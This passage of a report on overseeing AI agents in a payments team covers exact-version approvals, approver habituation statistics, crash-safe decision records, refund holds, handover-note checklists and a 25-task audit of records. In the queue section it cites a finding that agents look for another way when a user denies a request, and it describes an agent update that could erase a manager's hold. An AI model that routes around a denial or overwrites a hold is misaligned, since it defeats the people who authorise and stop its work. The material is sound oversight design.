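Ruth approves one exact version, and the release system refuses any other. *ANASSA* (2026), a design for agents that work with spatial data, also records what evidence the approver viewed. That record matters because approval requests are often hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the user had seen a command but not what it would do to the files. Ruth's screen therefore describes the effect of the release in plain words.

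People also need few enough requests that they can think about each one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of the commands they approved were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) offers better evidence. Reviewers of agents' code approved more of it over time and wrote 28 per cent fewer comments, and those whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Some may have had good reason to trust the agents more, but habit is the more likely explanation, according to the study.

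For this reason, under the payment record, the agent needs no approval to read files, edit a working copy or run tests. People decide about the review, the release and, later, the refunds. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts, and the study suggests saving stronger confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse.

The company can test whether its approvers still pay attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests showing approvers some faulty changes, which the system blocks before they can do harm, and counting how many they catch. It also suggests measuring how long approvals take and how often approvers edit or reject a proposal. The planted faults are the better measure because they are harder to game. The company should use the results to reduce the number of requests or improve the screen, and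 keep them out of Owen's performance review.

The approval must also be in the record before the agent acts. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that decides whether an agent's action may go ahead, stores the decision, and only then sends it. If the service can't store the decision, it doesn't send it. Shaw crashed, froze or disconnected parts of the system in 70 runs with 155,946 requests, and every decision that reached the requesting program was in the record. With a faster setting, which reported a decision as stored before it was safely on disk, crashes lost seven decisions in five runs. The record's hash chain still looked intact each time because it had only become shorter.

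At low load, storing the record took about 45 per cent of the server's time per decision. Even so, one customer organisation could get a median of about 58 decisions a second on a laptop. That is far more than a payments team needs, and the shop's main delay is waiting for Ruth.

Shaw's record also contained 4,548 decisions that arrived after the requesting program had stopped waiting. A recorded approval therefore doesn't prove that the action took place, which is why the payment record has separate lines for the approval and the release.

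### A queue that people can pause and reorder

The manager's hold on refunds works only if every system that could send a refund checks for the hold first. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that agents look for another way when a user denies a request. A note on the ticket would work only if every agent read it and complied. The shop's refund system should refuse all refunds for this fault until the manager lifts the hold.

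The hold also needs protection from accidental changes. On Corvic's board, an agent that updates a task replaces the whole entry, and if two agents write at the same time, the board keeps only the later update. Suppose a coding agent reads case 2108 at 09:11, the manager adds her hold at 09:12, and the agent posts its update at 09:13. The update would erase the hold without warning anyone. Agents therefore can't write to the hold or priority fields in the payment record. *cotomi Act* (2026) avoids the problem by having the user approve every change an agent proposes to a shared task board, but that would bring back the stream of requests that wears reviewers out.

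Agents can wait for people without using many tokens. On Corvic's board, an agent that needs an answer posts a task, stops, and starts again when somebody replies. In a simulation by Hunt and colleagues, this took about 920 tokens whether the wait lasted ten minutes or a day. An agent that checked every 15 minutes and reread its whole history used about 152,000 tokens in a day. A simple script that woke the agent used only about 205 tokens, but it left no record that people could read. With either the board or the script, customers bear almost all the burden of waiting for Owen.

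### Reasons written to a checklist

Hunt and colleagues also tested how well an agent can explain its work to a successor. In their simulation, an agent moved several database tables, started a long job and left a note. When the work resumed, the agent had to answer four questions about it from the note alone.

| Tables in the job | Correct with a note of the agent's own choosing | Correct with a note that followed a list of four facts |
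|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 50 | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 200 | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In the longest job, nearly all the failures happened because the agent hadn't written down how many tables it had already moved. This was an artificial task with one small model, but the difference is very large. It suggests that a form should ask for particular facts instead of offering an empty comment box like Tool Corp.'s.

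The payment record has fields for the cause of the fault, the alternative the team rejected and why they rejected it. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) attaches a one-line reason to each decision in its sample record, such as "Sensor replacement did not resolve the fault". Owen also writes a one-line reason when he returns a change. It helps the agent improve the fix, so he has an incentive to write it clearly at the time. His objection stays in the record after the agents have dealt with it, so an investigator can later see what the team considered.

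### People supervising agents through shared artifacts

Two recent studies examined how well people can direct agents through rules, status displays and documents that both can use.

*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that organises university seminars by email. Users can edit its policies, which are plain-language rules for things like when to stop writing to someone who doesn't reply. A dashboard shows who has answered, which dates are free and what everyone has written. Before each step, the agent shows its plan and the policy behind it. If no policy fits, it asks the user.

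Ten participants used the system on two consecutive days to fill four dates with four simulated speakers. Their comfort with letting the agent plan rose from about 5 to 6.5 on a seven-point scale, and their comfort with letting it write and send emails without confirmation rose from about 3 to 4.3. Comfort barely changed for emails asking a speaker to clarify something, because participants thought these required their own judgment. Two organisers then used the system for three real events, over 4 to 12 days each, and approved every action themselves. Both found it useful, but one said that real correspondence brought up situations the simulations had not.

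The agent's questions helped one participant who had skimmed a reply and wrongly thought everything was settled. Another came to trust the dashboard and planned to spend less time checking individual emails. That saves attention if the dashboard is right, but the study measured comfort and reliance, not whether participants would notice a wrong entry.

In *DocuTeam* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the shared artifact was a document. Twenty participants each improved two event plans, one for an academic workshop and one for a sports day, with 30 minutes for each. For one plan, they used agents that watched the document and started discussions beside the passages people had changed. For the other, they had to start and direct the agents' discussions themselves in a side panel.

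Two experienced event planners, who didn't know which system had produced which plan, rated the DocuTeam plans as more specific (3.25 against 2.28 out of 5), more novel and more relevant. They saw no clear difference in how workable the plans were. Participants sent an average of 2.7 messages to steer the DocuTeam agents, compared with 5.0 in the side panel, and reported a similar workload. All but two participants barely read the agents' summaries because they wanted to follow the discussion itself. But they had only one document, and a manager with forty tickets could not follow every discussion.

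Neither study tested whether someone who had been absent could later find out from the policies, dashboard or document who had authorised an action and why. The studies support giving the payments manager rules she can edit and a status view connected to the work, but they don't show that an auditor could rely on either.

### Testing the record on 25 finished tasks

A company can test whether its own records are adequate. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that, for agents that trade shares, a reviewer should be able to reconstruct a single decision from the records alone. None of the studies it surveyed recorded everything this would require. The test below, also a proposal, applies the same standard to finished tasks.

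1. List all the tasks that agents finished in the last three months, using the logs of the orchestrator and the release system rather than the ticket board.
2. Draw 25 tasks at random and give their records to someone who didn't work on them.
3. Ask the seven questions in the table. The reviewer may not ask colleagues or search the traces, and may answer "the record doesn't show this".
4. Compare each answer with another source, such as the rota, the release system or the people involved. Without this step, Corvic's three failed jobs would pass as finished.
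5. Count both missing and wrong answers as failures.

| Oversight function | Question about the finished task |
|---|---|
| See outstanding work | What remained to be done an hour after the task opened? |
| Find the owner | Which person was answerable for it at that time? |
| Confirm authorisation | Who approved the step that was hard to undo, for which version, and was it before the step? |
| Rely on a second check | Who checked the work, and what did they examine? |
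| Learn the reasons | Why did the team choose this solution over another? |
| Find patterns over time | Which earlier tasks had the same cause? |
| Stop or reorder work | Did anyone pause or move the task, and did the agents comply? |

In most tasks nobody will have used a hold, so the company should also place one on a few harmless jobs and time how long the agents take to stop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a similar list of eight questions, which also covers the model, memory and tool the agents used. An engineer needs those details to repair a fault, but they can stay in the trace.

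At 20 minutes a task, the reading takes a little over eight hours. The result gives only a rough estimate, as with the auditors' samples of 25 changes. Setting (1 − *p*)^25, the chance that the sample misses every faulty record, to 5 per cent gives an upper bound on *p*, the share of records that would fail:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113

So even if all 25 records pass, the company can say with 95 per cent confidence only that no more than about 11 per cent of its records would fail. If agents finished 1,000 tasks in the quarter, that could mean 113 failed records. One failure among the 25 raises the upper limit to about 18 per cent. The company would need 59 records without a failure to lower the limit to 5 per cent, and 299 to lower it to 1 per cent. The limit covers all seven questions together if the company counts a record as failed whenever any of its answers fails.

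Twenty-five tasks are still enough to reveal a common weakness. If a quarter of the records lacked a usable reason, the chance that the sample would include none of them would be less than one in a thousand. The company can then correct the field that failed and draw a new sample the next quarter. Nadia can also stop filling in a field if reviewers answer every question correctly without it and nobody needs it for the work.
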